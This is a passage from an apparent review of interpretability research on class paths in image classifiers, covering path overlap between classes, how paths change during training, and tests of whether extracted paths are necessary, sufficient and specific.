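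Qiu and colleagues also use categories to explain how density grew as they merged ResNet-50's class paths. It rose quickly over the first 50 or so ImageNet classes and then much more slowly. If all classes had the same path, density would stop growing after the first class, and if the paths were disjoint and equally large, it would grow in a straight line. In their explanation, ImageNet has around 100 basic categories, and a class from a new category adds many synapses, while a class from a category already included adds few.

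However, random paths would produce the same kind of curve. Suppose each class path is a random 5% of the synapses in the overall path, regardless of category. The first 50 classes would cover 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% of the overall path, and the other 950 could add only the remaining 8%.

Categories might even be expected to delay the bend. If there were 100 categories of ten classes each, 50 randomly chosen classes would come from only about 40 of them. Classes from the other 60 or so would still add many new synapses, and it would take about 200 classes to cover nearly 90 categories.

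The order in which classes are merged also matters, and Qiu and colleagues don't give it. ImageNet's usual order begins with fish, birds, amphibians and reptiles. If they followed it, the curve levelled off before any dogs or trucks were merged, which would mean that trucks mostly use synapses that fish and birds already use. That would be better evidence for sharing than for specialisation. A clearer test would merge the classes in several random orders and then category by category. If categories matter, the category-by-category curve should jump whenever a new category begins.

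### Painting out the object

The paths for two breeds of dog might also overlap because people photograph both on grass. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues designed the experiments in *Seeing Through Circuits* to reduce this problem. They extracted class paths from two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet's labels and the other, OpenCLIP, trained to match pictures with captions. OpenCLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class.

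Their paths consist of edges rather than units. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which move information between image patches, and a small fully connected network. Each head and network adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. An edge is one component's contribution to the input of a later one. Counting edges can show that two classes use the same head but that its output goes to different later components for each class.

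Żukowska and colleagues limited the search by giving all the heads in a layer a single shared input. This leaves about 2,000 edges in a network with 12 layers of 12 heads and more than 80 million weights. Each edge therefore carries many numbers, and two classes can share an edge while using different parts of what it carries.

The researchers selected the edges by activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another image. Each photograph had a second version in which software had removed the object and filled the gap to match its surroundings. After running both versions through the network, the researchers switched one edge at a time to its activations from the version without the object. If the score for the class barely changed, they left the edge switched and dropped it from the path. Otherwise, they restored its original activations and kept it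 in the path.

Suppose three edges contribute 6, 3 and 2 to the score for "zebra". With the zebra painted out, they contribute 1, 3 and 1.5. Switching the first edge to its painted-out value lowers the score by 5, so it stays in the path. Backward tracing would have ranked the next edge second, but switching it changes nothing, perhaps because it responds to the grass, which is in both versions.

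Żukowska and colleagues used 128 photographs per class to find paths through the label-trained network that contain fewer than 10% of its edges. Each path kept nearly all of the network's accuracy on its class. The best existing method they tried needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

In OpenCLIP, the path for the Pembroke corgi overlaps far more with the path for the Cardigan corgi than with those for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver's path overlaps most with the paths for rifles and assault rifles, and little with those for animals. Since the background is the same in both versions of each photograph, grass alone is unlikely to explain why dog classes share paths. The control is imperfect because a lead or a hand holding a gun may remain after the dog or gun is painted over, and an edge that responds only to a dog on grass would still enter the path.

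Path size may also contribute, because in OpenCLIP Żukowska and colleagues used the same pruning threshold for most of the dog breeds but thresholds up to about twice as high for some other classes. Repeating the comparison with paths of equal size would help.

### How similar is a class to itself?

Żukowska and colleagues extracted each class's path 20 times, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time, and found a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8 between two paths for the same class. Similarity rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128. Edges leading out of attention heads were the least stable.

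Differences between paths extracted for the same class suggest that the network contains interchangeable edges. If either of two edges is enough, the search can remove one but not both, and a small difference between samples may decide which one stays. Suppose a class needs 100 fixed edges and one edge from each of 50 interchangeable pairs. Two extractions would each contain 150 edges and share the 100 fixed ones plus, on average, 25 of the others, which gives a similarity of 125/175 = 0.71. Two classes that relied on exactly the same parts of the network would also score about 0.71, so a similarity of 0.7 between two breeds of dog could mean that the network treats them identically.

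Dog breeds share far more edges with each other than with unrelated classes, even when the comparison includes only edges that appear in all 20 paths for each class. The overlap among dogs therefore isn't due to which photographs were sampled.

Research on language models shows that variation between extractions can easily hide a difference between groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares paths for inputs from different frequency bands in five models. In every model, paths from the same band were more similar than paths from different bands, but they shared only 8 to 55 more edges, out of 400 to 3,600 in each path. The gap in similarity was 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation between repeated samples.

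Żukowska and colleagues also searched for paths that handle two classes at once, using pairs from ten very different classes such as tench, churches and parachutes. Most edges in these paths also appeared in both classes' separate paths. This suggests that even unrelated classes share many edges, but the comparison exaggerates the overlap. An edge counted as part of a class's path if it appeared in any of the repeated extractions, so each additional extraction made a match more likely.

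### A smaller difference across a hundred classes

Zhang independently tested another vision transformer, using 100 ImageNet classes from 13 groups chosen by meaning. Classes from the same group again had more similar paths, but the average difference in Jaccard similarity was only 0.023 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.033). This difference barely changed when Zhang pruned up to 90% of the network's weights and retrained the rest.

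This effect is much weaker than the corgi example might suggest. The two corgis are an unusually close pair, while Zhang's figure averages over all pairs in all groups. Zhang also counted nodes, most of which are single activations, rather than edges between large components. The choice of unit can greatly change the measured overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared paths for different tasks in language models. Their similarities ranged from 0.62 to 1 for large components in one family of models, but the average was never above 0.12 for neurons.

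Zhang's paths may also contain many nodes that the class doesn't need. Zhang trained new masks for 20 classes with a stronger penalty on size. In the 18 classes where a comparison was possible, the new paths were as faithful as the trimmed originals, but their share of the network's nodes was 7.3 percentage points lower, a large reduction given that the main paths averaged 15%. If the unnecessary nodes are partly arbitrary, they would dilute any difference between related and unrelated classes. Zhang didn't repeat the extractions, so it isn't clear how much this affects the similarity between classes.

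### Appearance, meaning or background?

The two corgi classes look alike and are both dogs. Painting out the object removes its fur and shape along with everything else that makes it a dog, so patching can't separate appearance from meaning.

Class labels alone don't indicate that "Pembroke corgi" is closer to "Cardigan corgi" than to "revolver". If a network trained only on labels uses the same path for both corgi breeds, their pictures must have something in common, such as colour, body parts or background. OpenCLIP is trained on captions, which may describe both breeds as dogs. It also scores each class by its name, and two names that contain "corgi" probably give similar scores for the same picture, so tracing back from those scores should give similar paths. The corgi and revolver examples both come from OpenCLIP, so language may partly explain them.

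Researchers often measure closeness in meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra compared WordNet with the overlap between ten subnetworks, one for each CIFAR-10 class. They trained these subnetworks from the same starting weights rather than extracting them from a trained classifier. In the deeper layers, the subnetworks for cats, dogs, horses and deer had similarities of 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for unrelated classes. Vehicles are also related in meaning but showed a weaker pattern. Stefański and colleagues attribute this to appearance, since planes, ships and cars look different and only cars and trucks are much alike. The results fit appearance better than meaning, but the differences are small, and paths in a trained classifier may follow a different pattern.

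An earlier grouping fits neither explanation well. In *HSD-CNN*, SaiRam, Patra and colleagues (2018) built a tree of classes from VGG-16. They measured how strongly a small change to each channel would affect the probability of each class, then grouped classes that were sensitive to the same channels. For CIFAR-10, this put horses in a group with planes, cars and trucks. They caution that the tree reflects how much features affect each class, not how similar the classes are. The clustering also has to put every class somewhere, so the horse's position may not mean much.

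Meaning and appearance are hard to separate because they usually go together. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, found that the two are correlated across the classes of CIFAR-100, with exceptions such as orchids and sunflowers, which are both flowers but don't look much alike. Conversely, *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) reports that a network's outputs placed soccer balls close to football helmets, although the two are far apart in WordNet. This example is ambiguous, since both objects are round and often appear on a sports field.

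Appearance may matter more than meaning in determining which classes share paths. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares human judgements of similarity with the activations of an image classifier. People relied mainly on meaning, while the network relied mainly on visual properties. This is only indirect evidence about paths, because two classes can have different activations on the same path.

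A better experiment would choose pairs for which the explanations make different predictions:

| Pair | Close in meaning? | Similar in appearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Pembroke corgi and Cardigan corgi | Yes | Yes |
| Orchid and sunflower | Yes | No |
| Soccer ball and football helmet | No | Yes |
| Revolver and tench | No | No |

The paths for the ball and the helmet should overlap more than those for the two flowers if appearance determines which classes share paths, and less if meaning does. Testing this would require many pairs of each kind, paths of equal size and repeated extractions for every class.

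It would also need more than one measure of appearance. Brust and Denzler tried five, ranging from differences between pixels to the mistakes that trained networks make. The rankings from these measures had an average correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.89 for five measures of meaning. A researcher who controlled only for pixel differences could easily mistake a shared shape for a shared meaning.

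Researchers could test the effect of background by pasting the same objects onto different backgrounds and extracting the paths again. The edited photographs in *Seeing Through Circuits* come from ForAug, a dataset built for recombining objects and backgrounds. If the ball and the helmet share less of their paths when neither is on a sports field, part of their overlap came from the field. Researchers could test the effect of language by training the same network twice on the same pictures, once with labels and once with captions. If orchids and sunflowers share much more of their paths in the network trained with captions, the captions are the likely cause.

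## How do class paths change during training?

Researchers can learn whether class paths were separate from the start or drew apart during training by extracting them from checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved as it trains. Qiu and colleagues did this in an appendix to their study. This analysis is the most direct evidence on the question, but it follows only one network.

### Eight checkpoints of one ResNet

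The network was a ResNet trained on ImageNet. If each training step used 64 images, the eight checkpoints fall after whole passes through the 1.28 million training images:

| Passes completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.5% | 31.6% | 37.4% | 42.9% | 51.8% | 55.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |

Qiu and colleagues divide training into three phases. In Phase 1, path density stays constant while the similarity between classes rises. In Phase 2, density falls fast, and class paths become less similar in their weights but not in their synapses. In Phase 3, weight density rises slightly while weight similarity keeps falling.

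Eight checkpoints are not many for identifying three phases, and half of them come from the first four of 118 passes. With a single run, it is also hard to tell a slight change, such as the rise in weight density, from random variation. Phase 1 does not cover the very start of training, because there is no checkpoint from before training and the network already labels 18.5% of images correctly after one pass, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

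### The three phases against chance

Two random paths overlap more if they are denser, so each change in similarity needs comparing with the change in density. (This assumes that the class paths became thinner or thicker along with the density that Qiu and colleagues report.)

Density is constant in Phase 1, so chance overlap should be too. The rise in similarity then means that classes share more of their paths over time, which is the opposite of specialisation. This would make sense if the network first learned features that help with nearly every class, such as edges.

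However, Qiu and colleagues merge only the images that the network classifies correctly, so each class path combined more images as training went on, and this alone makes class paths more alike. If accuracy was similar on the training images, the average class path combined about 240 images after one pass and 550 after four, though some classes may have had far fewer. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, found that a few dominant classes act as hubs of confusion early in training. If the ResNet also favoured a few classes at first, their paths would have been much larger than the rest, and paths of very unequal size can't be very similar. Similarity would then rise as the sizes evened out. Larger class paths should also have raised the density, though, unless the paths of single images were becoming sparser at the same time.

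Phase 2 is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a layer applies six weights, a to f, at two positions, which makes 12 synapses, and the paths for cats and dogs both shrink:

| | Start of Phase 2 | End of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat path | a1, a2, b1, c1, d1, e1 | a1, a2, d1 |
| Dog path | a1, a2, b1, c1, d2, e2 | a1, a2, e2 |
| Synapse density | 50% | 25% |
| Synapse similarity (chance overlap) | 0.50 (0.33) | 0.50 (0.14) |
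| Weight density | 83% | 33% |
| Weight similarity (chance overlap) | 1.00 (0.71) | 0.33 (0.20) |

Weight similarity falls by 0.67, but chance overlap falls by 0.51, so most of the fall comes from the paths getting thinner. At the start, the cat and dog paths both use weights d and e, but at different positions. Once each class drops one of these synapses, the two paths no longer have d and e in common. A fall in weight similarity during Phase 2 is therefore poor evidence that classes are separating.

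The constant synapse similarity is more informative because it means that cats and dogs mostly lost the same synapses. If each had lost a random half, they would have ended up sharing about one synapse in five, and their similarity would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. So in Phase 2, synapses seem to drop out of many classes' paths at once across the whole network, and the remaining paths overlap more than random ones would.

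That conclusion depends on drawing the random paths from the whole network. If we draw them only from the overall path, and the overall path shrinks as fast as the class paths, chance overlap doesn't change. Constant similarity would then mean that the classes share the remaining synapses to the same extent as before. Neither comparison shows the synapses becoming more specialised in Phase 2.

In Phase 3, density rises while similarity falls. Suppose a network has six weights, and the cat path grows from {a, d} to {a, b, d} while the dog path grows from {a, e} to {a, c, e}. Weight density rises from 33% to 50%, which raises chance overlap from 0.20 to 0.33, but similarity falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Thinning can't explain the fall in similarity, because the paths are getting denser. The growing number of correctly labelled images can't explain it either, because that should make the paths more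 alike. Phase 3 is therefore the best evidence in the study that classes specialise.

The remaining worry is that density might shift between layers. Suppose a network has two equally large layers, and class paths at first keep 90% of one and 10% of the other, then later keep 55% of both. Density rises from 50% to 55%, but chance overlap falls from 0.69 to 0.38. A shift like this could lower similarity across the whole network, so the test needs repeating for each layer separately.

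### Does the network memorise and then compress?

Qiu and colleagues connect their phases with information-bottleneck theory, in which a network first memorises its training data and then compresses what it has stored. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe this using mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. If a layer responds to its inputs with eight equally common patterns of activation, the pattern carries 3 bits of information about the input. If training merges these into two equally common patterns, 1 bit remains, which may be enough for a yes-or-no label.

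Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained very small fully connected networks, with layers of 12 units narrowing to 2, from 50 random starting points to sort 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. The layers quickly gained information about the label, then spent most of the training losing information about the input. This compression began once the training errors were small, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed it was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

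The thinning of paths in Phase 2 resembles compression. But Saxe, Bansal and colleagues showed in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) that the original result depends on the activation function. The small networks used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby calculated mutual information by dividing this range into 30 equal bins and treating all activations in the same bin as identical.

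Suppose one image gives a unit a sum of 0.3 and another gives it 0.5. After tanh, these become 0.29 and 0.46, which fall into different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the sums are 3 and 5, and tanh turns them into 0.995 and 0.9999. Both now fall into the top bin, so the measured information drops, although the unit still gives the two images different values.

ReLU has no upper limit, so large activations don't pile up in this way. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which ResNets also use, the compression disappeared in both the small networks and larger ones trained on MNIST. They also found that compression and good generalisation could each occur without the other. Compression appeared even when they trained on all the data at every step, which removes the random noise that causes compression according to the theory.

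Later results are mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews some results that do show compression in ReLU networks, including a study of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Much of the disagreement is about measurement. In an ordinary network with continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite, and binning makes the estimate finite.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by studying layers whose units output only 0 or 1. They calculate that 10,000 test images are enough to measure such a layer reliably only if it has about ten units or fewer. They trained 375 networks within that limit. In most experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, but stronger compression didn't consistently go with better generalisation.

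In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar measured how well a second model could reconstruct the image from a layer's activations, using networks including ResNet and VGG. The reconstruction error stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, and finally rose. The late rise suggests that layers lose detail about the image, even with ReLU. These three phases may not correspond to those of Qiu and colleagues, because path density and reconstruction error measure different things.

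Path density can also change without a change in mutual information. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the path goes from using both to using one. The path becomes less dense, but the layer carries as much information about the image as before.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw compression begin when the training errors were already small. In the ResNet, Phase 2 had ended by the time accuracy reached 70.1%, when the network was still improving. A smaller finding by Saxe and colleagues fits better. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, their networks lost information about it while learning the task, not afterwards. So the paths may thin because the network stops using what doesn't help it classify, which wouldn't require a separate compression stage.

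### Fewer active units, then more

An image path can include only active units, so paths could also thin simply because training leaves fewer units active.

Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Compressing DMA Engine*, measured the share of non-zero activations in AlexNet throughout training. They wanted to speed up transfers between the graphics processor and the computer's main memory by compressing activations that contain many zeros. They ran the same 50 images through the network every 2,000 steps, for 226,000 steps. In every layer except the first, the share fell steeply at the start and then gradually recovered. In the first layer, it stayed within two percentage points of 50% throughout. Five other convolutional networks behaved in much the same way.

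Rhu and colleagues suggest that the network first learns which features it can ignore, and later picks up useful ones it had neglected. They think the recovery is also related to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which researchers usually cut when progress stalls. In the ResNet, accuracy rose by only 4 points between passes 10 and 25, then by 14 points over the next 25. A jump like that often follows a cut in the learning rate. When the later phases occur might therefore depend on the training schedule, and a run with a constant learning rate would test this.

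Changes in activation density could help explain why paths thin in Phase 2 and why weight density rises a little in Phase 3. They can't explain why weight similarity falls in Phase 3, since more active units should, if anything, lead to more overlap. The share of active units also doesn't show which classes activate them. If cats and dogs each activate 20% of a layer, they could share all of those units or none. The comparison with Qiu and colleagues is loose because none of the six networks was a ResNet.

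### Class-selective units in the first few passes

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, did measure how units treat different classes, and they used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each channel, they found the class with the highest average activation, $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the average for all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

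$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A channel that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Equal averages for all classes would give 0, and a response to only one class would give 1.

Selectivity rose sharply in all parts of the network during the first pass through the data. In the first three of ResNet-50's four main stages, it dropped again over the next three to five passes and then settled slowly. It stayed high only in the last stage. One might instead have expected selectivity to rise along with accuracy and then level off.

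Ranadive and colleagues then switched off channels at different points in training, starting with the most selective ones. In the network's early and middle stages, removing selective channels generally did more damage in the first few epochs than later, although the pattern was less clear in one of these stages. Removing random channels did about the same damage throughout training, and always more than removing selective ones, so selective channels in these stages mattered less than average even when they mattered most. In the last stage, selective channels mattered more than random ones throughout training.

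They also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle stages. Applying the penalty from the first pass clearly lowered accuracy, while starting it after five passes made little difference. Early selectivity is therefore useful for learning, even though the trained network hardly depends on it. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network first learns crude shortcuts, with early layers picking out classes directly and later layers passing the result along. In support of this, they found that activations in early and late layers were much more alike in the first few passes than afterwards. Each of these experiments used 5 to 10 separately trained networks, so the results are far more secure than those of the path study.

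Falling selectivity could explain why class paths become more alike in Phase 1. The first checkpoint comes after one pass through the training data, just when units start to become less selective, and paths would become more alike as units stop favouring a single class. If so, Qiu and colleagues missed an earlier period in which the paths moved apart, and a few checkpoints from within the first pass would show it.

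Phase 3 is harder to reconcile with these results, because selectivity in the early and middle stages didn't rise again late in training. Any late specialisation in those stages would have to come from classes using different connections between units that respond to many classes. This is possible, since Hamblin and colleagues found a filter in AlexNet that terriers and metal lines activate through different connections. The specialisation could also be confined to the last stage.

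### Before and after training

Khaitan and Banerjee measured untrained networks, which the checkpoints do not include, as well as networks trained on the true labels. In some cases, they also included networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. For each network, they calculated the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between classes, based on how often each connection is significant. They also tested the networks on unfamiliar images. For ImageNet, these came from ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of the same objects, such as a cartoon penguin or a toy cheeseburger. For CIFAR-10, the table gives the results on matching classes from TinyImageNet.

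| Network and layer | Untrained | Random labels | True labels | True labels, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, last layer | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | – | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 0.000 | – | 0.121 | 0.034 |
| AlexNet for CIFAR-10, last layer | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| AlexNet for CIFAR-10, layer before last | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.123 | 0.061 |

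Training on true labels increases the divergence in every network, by a factor of 45 in InceptionV3, while training on random labels barely changes it. Khaitan and Banerjee conclude that the measure can distinguish learning from memorisation. The divergence is much smaller on unfamiliar images, so part of the separation between classes depends on the images resembling the training data.

The method covers only fully connected layers, and InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 have just one, which produces the output. A network that labels images correctly has to respond differently to different classes in that layer, so the large divergence may add little to what we know from its accuracy. AlexNet's second-to-last layer is a better test. Divergence there rises by a factor of 6, compared with 23 in the last layer.

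The rule for significance is also odd. As printed, a connection counts if the size of its contribution exceeds the unit's total multiplied by the number of inputs. If three inputs contribute 4, 3 and −1, the total is 6 and the threshold is 18, so none of them counts. If they contribute −4, −3 and 1, the threshold is −18, so all of them count. Dividing by the number of inputs would make more sense, but every connection into a unit with a negative total would still count. These "paths" may therefore largely reflect which units have negative totals. The paths of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, consist of the contributions that raise a unit's value.

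The comparison with random labels also has problems. Khaitan and Banerjee trained the random-label network for 250 passes and analysed the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. A network that learns shuffled labels should never do better than chance on new images, so that checkpoint could come from almost any point in training, including the beginning. This alone might explain why it looks so much like an untrained network. And if they grouped the images by their true classes, memorising other labels would not have required the network to separate those groups. Grouping the training images by the shuffled labels would show whether memorising also creates separate paths. The InceptionV3 trained on true labels was a public checkpoint rather than a run matched to the random-label one.

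In Khaitan and Banerjee's figures, the entropy of the classes rises with training, meaning that images of one class become less consistent in the connections they use, though the paper reports that entropy falls. A connection has an entropy of 0 if it is significant for all or none of a class's images, and the maximum, 0.69, if it is significant for half. The average rose from 0.04 to 0.30 in InceptionV3 and from 0.03 to 0.46 in ResNet-50. This suggests that nearly every image uses the same connections in an untrained network, whatever its class, and that training makes the connections depend on the image. Divergence grows faster than entropy, from 0.19 to 1.22 times the entropy in InceptionV3, so some of the new variation is between classes.

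In Khaitan and Banerjee's experiments, training had no consistent effect on density. In InceptionV3, training on true labels made the paths sparser and training on random labels made them denser. In the last layer of AlexNet, both made them denser. In the layer before it, the untrained network's paths were fairly dense, and both kinds of training made them sparser, random labels more so. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that density has an ideal range, and that paths that are too sparse indicate memorisation while paths that are too dense indicate a lack of useful features. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and they trained only one network for each condition.

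## Do the extracted paths do the classifying?

The density and overlap of class paths matter only if the network uses those paths to classify. Researchers test this by switching off the path to see whether the network needs it, or by switching off everything else to see whether the path is enough on its own.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A path is sufficient if it gives the network's answer when run alone. It is necessary if the rest of the network can't give that answer. It is specific to a class if removing it reduces accuracy on that class more than on others.

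Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" whenever the cat unit's value is above 5, and two whisker detectors, A and B, each add 6 to it. Either detector is sufficient for the label, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other's 6. The network therefore has two sufficient paths with no whisker detector in common, and the label changes only if both detectors are removed.

Now suppose A and B both take their input from an edge detector, which also feeds the units that recognise dogs. The path made up of the edge detector and A is sufficient, and this time it is also necessary, because neither whisker detector works without the edge detector. But removing the path harms the recognition of dogs as much as cats, so it isn't specific. A path can pass a necessity test just because it includes something that every class needs.

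### Removing the most important channels

The gates are trained to preserve an image's top prediction, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether the paths were necessary. For each image, they switched off channels on its path in an otherwise intact VGG-16, starting with those that had the largest gates. Removing the top 1% of the path's channels lowered accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, from about 71% to 37%. The average path has about 570 channels, so this 1% is five or six channels, or 0.13% of the network's total. Removing the whole path lowered accuracy almost to zero.

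The effect is large, but the experiment has no control with channels from outside the path. Wang and colleagues compared removing the largest gates first with removing the smallest first. VGG-16's first layer has only 64 channels, so removing a few might hurt the classification of any image. A fair control would remove the same number of off-path channels, with similar activations, from the same layers. The experiment also doesn't test specificity, which would require switching off the channels found for a cat picture and then running a picture of a truck.

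In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of language models, Li and Subramani build the first control into their definition of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a random set} - \text{accuracy without the path}}{\text{accuracy of the full network}}$$

The random set comes from outside the path and matches its size and mix of component types. If the full network's accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 60% when a random set is removed and to 20% when the path is removed, necessity is 0.5. Without the control, the path would seem responsible for three quarters of the accuracy.

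The best evidence of specificity in an image classifier comes from an experiment by Zhang that restored deleted weights. Zhang deleted 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining, which damaged some classes more than others. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights and measured how much of the class's lost log-probability this recovered. Zhang compared restoring weights inside the class's own path, inside the paths of three other classes, and between randomly chosen nodes, using the same number of weights each time.

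Summed over all classes, restoring the deleted weights in each class's own path undid most of the damage, and far more than restoring weights elsewhere. A further control used weights from outside the path, matched to the path's weights by layer and by the score used to choose which weights to delete. This makes it unlikely that the path's weights helped only because they were larger or came from more sensitive layers. The result supports a role for the paths in classification overall, though some individual classes may not follow the pattern.

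### Can pruning wake silent units?

Khakzar and colleagues object that a path can reproduce the network's output perfectly and still have little to do with how the network produced it, because pruning changes the activations of the units that remain. A unit with zero activation for an image can become active once pruning removes the units that were suppressing it.

Suppose two active units, P and Q, feed two units in the next layer, V and W. V receives 2 from P and 1 from Q, so its activation is 3. W receives 3 from P and −4 from Q, for a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The cat unit adds up V and W:

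| | Full network | Without Q | Without Q and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 2 | removed |
| W | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat unit | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Removing Q lowers V by 1 but also activates W. Removing V then returns the cat unit to exactly 3. The remaining path, from P through W, gives the right value but relies on a unit that was inactive in the full network. If W responds to car wheels, for example, someone studying this path would wrongly conclude that the network uses wheels to recognise cats.

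Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately perverse pruning method to show that this can happen on a large scale. It scores each unit by its activation times its gradient, removes the active unit with the lowest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. A normal version would remove silent units first, because their scores are zero, but this one skips them. In the example, the first scores are 3 for V, 2 for P, 1 for Q and 0 for W, so the method skips W and removes Q. The scores are then 5 for P, 3 for W and 2 for V, so it removes V next.

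They applied this to VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet images. After they pruned 90% of the units, about 69% of the remaining ones had been silent in the full network. For the learned gates of Wang and colleagues, all starting at 1, the figure was about 8%. The 69% comes from a method designed to fail, so it shows only that a path can preserve the output even if most of its units were silent in the full network. The 8% is a better guide to the published paths and is fairly reassuring.

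Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that would produce the strongest response from a path. For a photograph of figs, the images for most of the paths found by pruning resembled noise, but those for paths found with gates that started at 1 did not.

Khakzar and colleagues instead rank units by their contribution in the intact network and keep the highest. One version uses activation times gradient, calculated once. The other averages the gradient while scaling the activation up from zero to its full value, which takes 50 runs. Both give an inactive unit a score of zero, so it can't enter the path. They also freeze the other units at the values they had in the full network, rather than setting them to zero, so no inactive unit can become active. Images generated from these paths still showed figs with only 2% of the units left.

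If every unit outside the path is frozen at its original value, the output for that image can't change, so even an empty path would pass a sufficiency test. Khakzar and colleagues instead used the gradient through the path to find the important pixels, then removed those pixels and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, the area under the resulting accuracy curve was 0.574, compared with 0.741 when they scored the pixels directly by the averaging method. A lower area is better, because removing important pixels should reduce accuracy. This is good evidence that the chosen units respond to relevant parts of the picture, but it doesn't show that they could classify it on their own.

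A unit can also affect the classification by being inactive. Suppose a snout detector usually has an activation of 3 and lowers the cat unit's value. When the detector is inactive, the cat unit's value is higher than it would be with the detector's usual activation. Khakzar and colleagues count this as no contribution because they compare each activation with zero. Zhang replaces missing units with their average activations, so an inactive unit can belong in the path. The objection is also weaker for class paths than for image paths, since a unit that is inactive for one cat picture may be active for many others.

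### Several good paths for one image

The two whisker detectors in the first example have a real counterpart. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defined a path as the smallest set of units that preserves a prediction. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, the most active unit responded to the ball, but the method left that unit out and selected units for the dog's ears and head.

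Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended an earlier study of the same title, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, and found that the smallest set may not be unique. They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two almost equally good paths for one picture of a deer. Each path contained a different channel that detected a deer's head.

Such duplicates, like the interchangeable edges in vision transformers, can make two paths look more different than they need to be. Cao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differences between paths, so that the method tends to select channels that another path already uses. This removes some arbitrary differences but also raises overlap. High overlap found this way shows only that shared channels would be enough, not that the network itself shares them.

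### Keeping the units that survive a change of images

A path depends partly on which photographs are used to find it, so *Certified Circuits* takes a vote across many runs and keeps only the units that don't depend much on that choice. In their main experiments on images, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues used 1,000 runs, and each photograph had a 60% chance of being left out of any given run. A unit was "in" if more than 95% of the runs included it and "out" if more than 95% excluded it. Otherwise the method abstained, and the unit was left out of the path.

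The guarantee comes from counting the runs that a change can't affect. Replacing one photograph doesn't change the results of the roughly 60% of runs that leave it out. In the worst case, a unit that was in the path loses the votes of the other 40%, but it still has more than 95 − 40 = 55% of the votes, which is a majority. Replacing two photographs leaves only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the runs unaffected, and the unit could fall to 31%, so the guarantee covers just one change.

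Leaving more photographs out of each run strengthens the guarantee. With 99% left out, a unit keeps its majority after any 59 changes. But with 50 photographs, many runs would then have none, and Anani and colleagues needed about 1,000 photographs per class for this to work well.

The paper's proof shows only that a unit keeps its majority within the guaranteed number of edits, and a majority is less than the 95% a unit needs to enter the path. A unit can't go from "in" to "out", but it can drop out of the path if the method abstains on it. The certified path can therefore change within that number of edits, although the paper states that it can't.

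Anani and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-101 with 100 ImageNet classes and 50 photographs of each. They also used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of a class's images that received that class's label:

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary path | Certified path |
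|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified paths kept 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary paths. For the class "digital watch", the units on which the method abstained mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear near a watch. Requiring 95% of the votes worked much better than requiring a simple majority in the same 1,000 runs, so averaging over runs doesn't explain the whole improvement. But in a vision transformer, certified and ordinary paths differed in accuracy by at most about two points.

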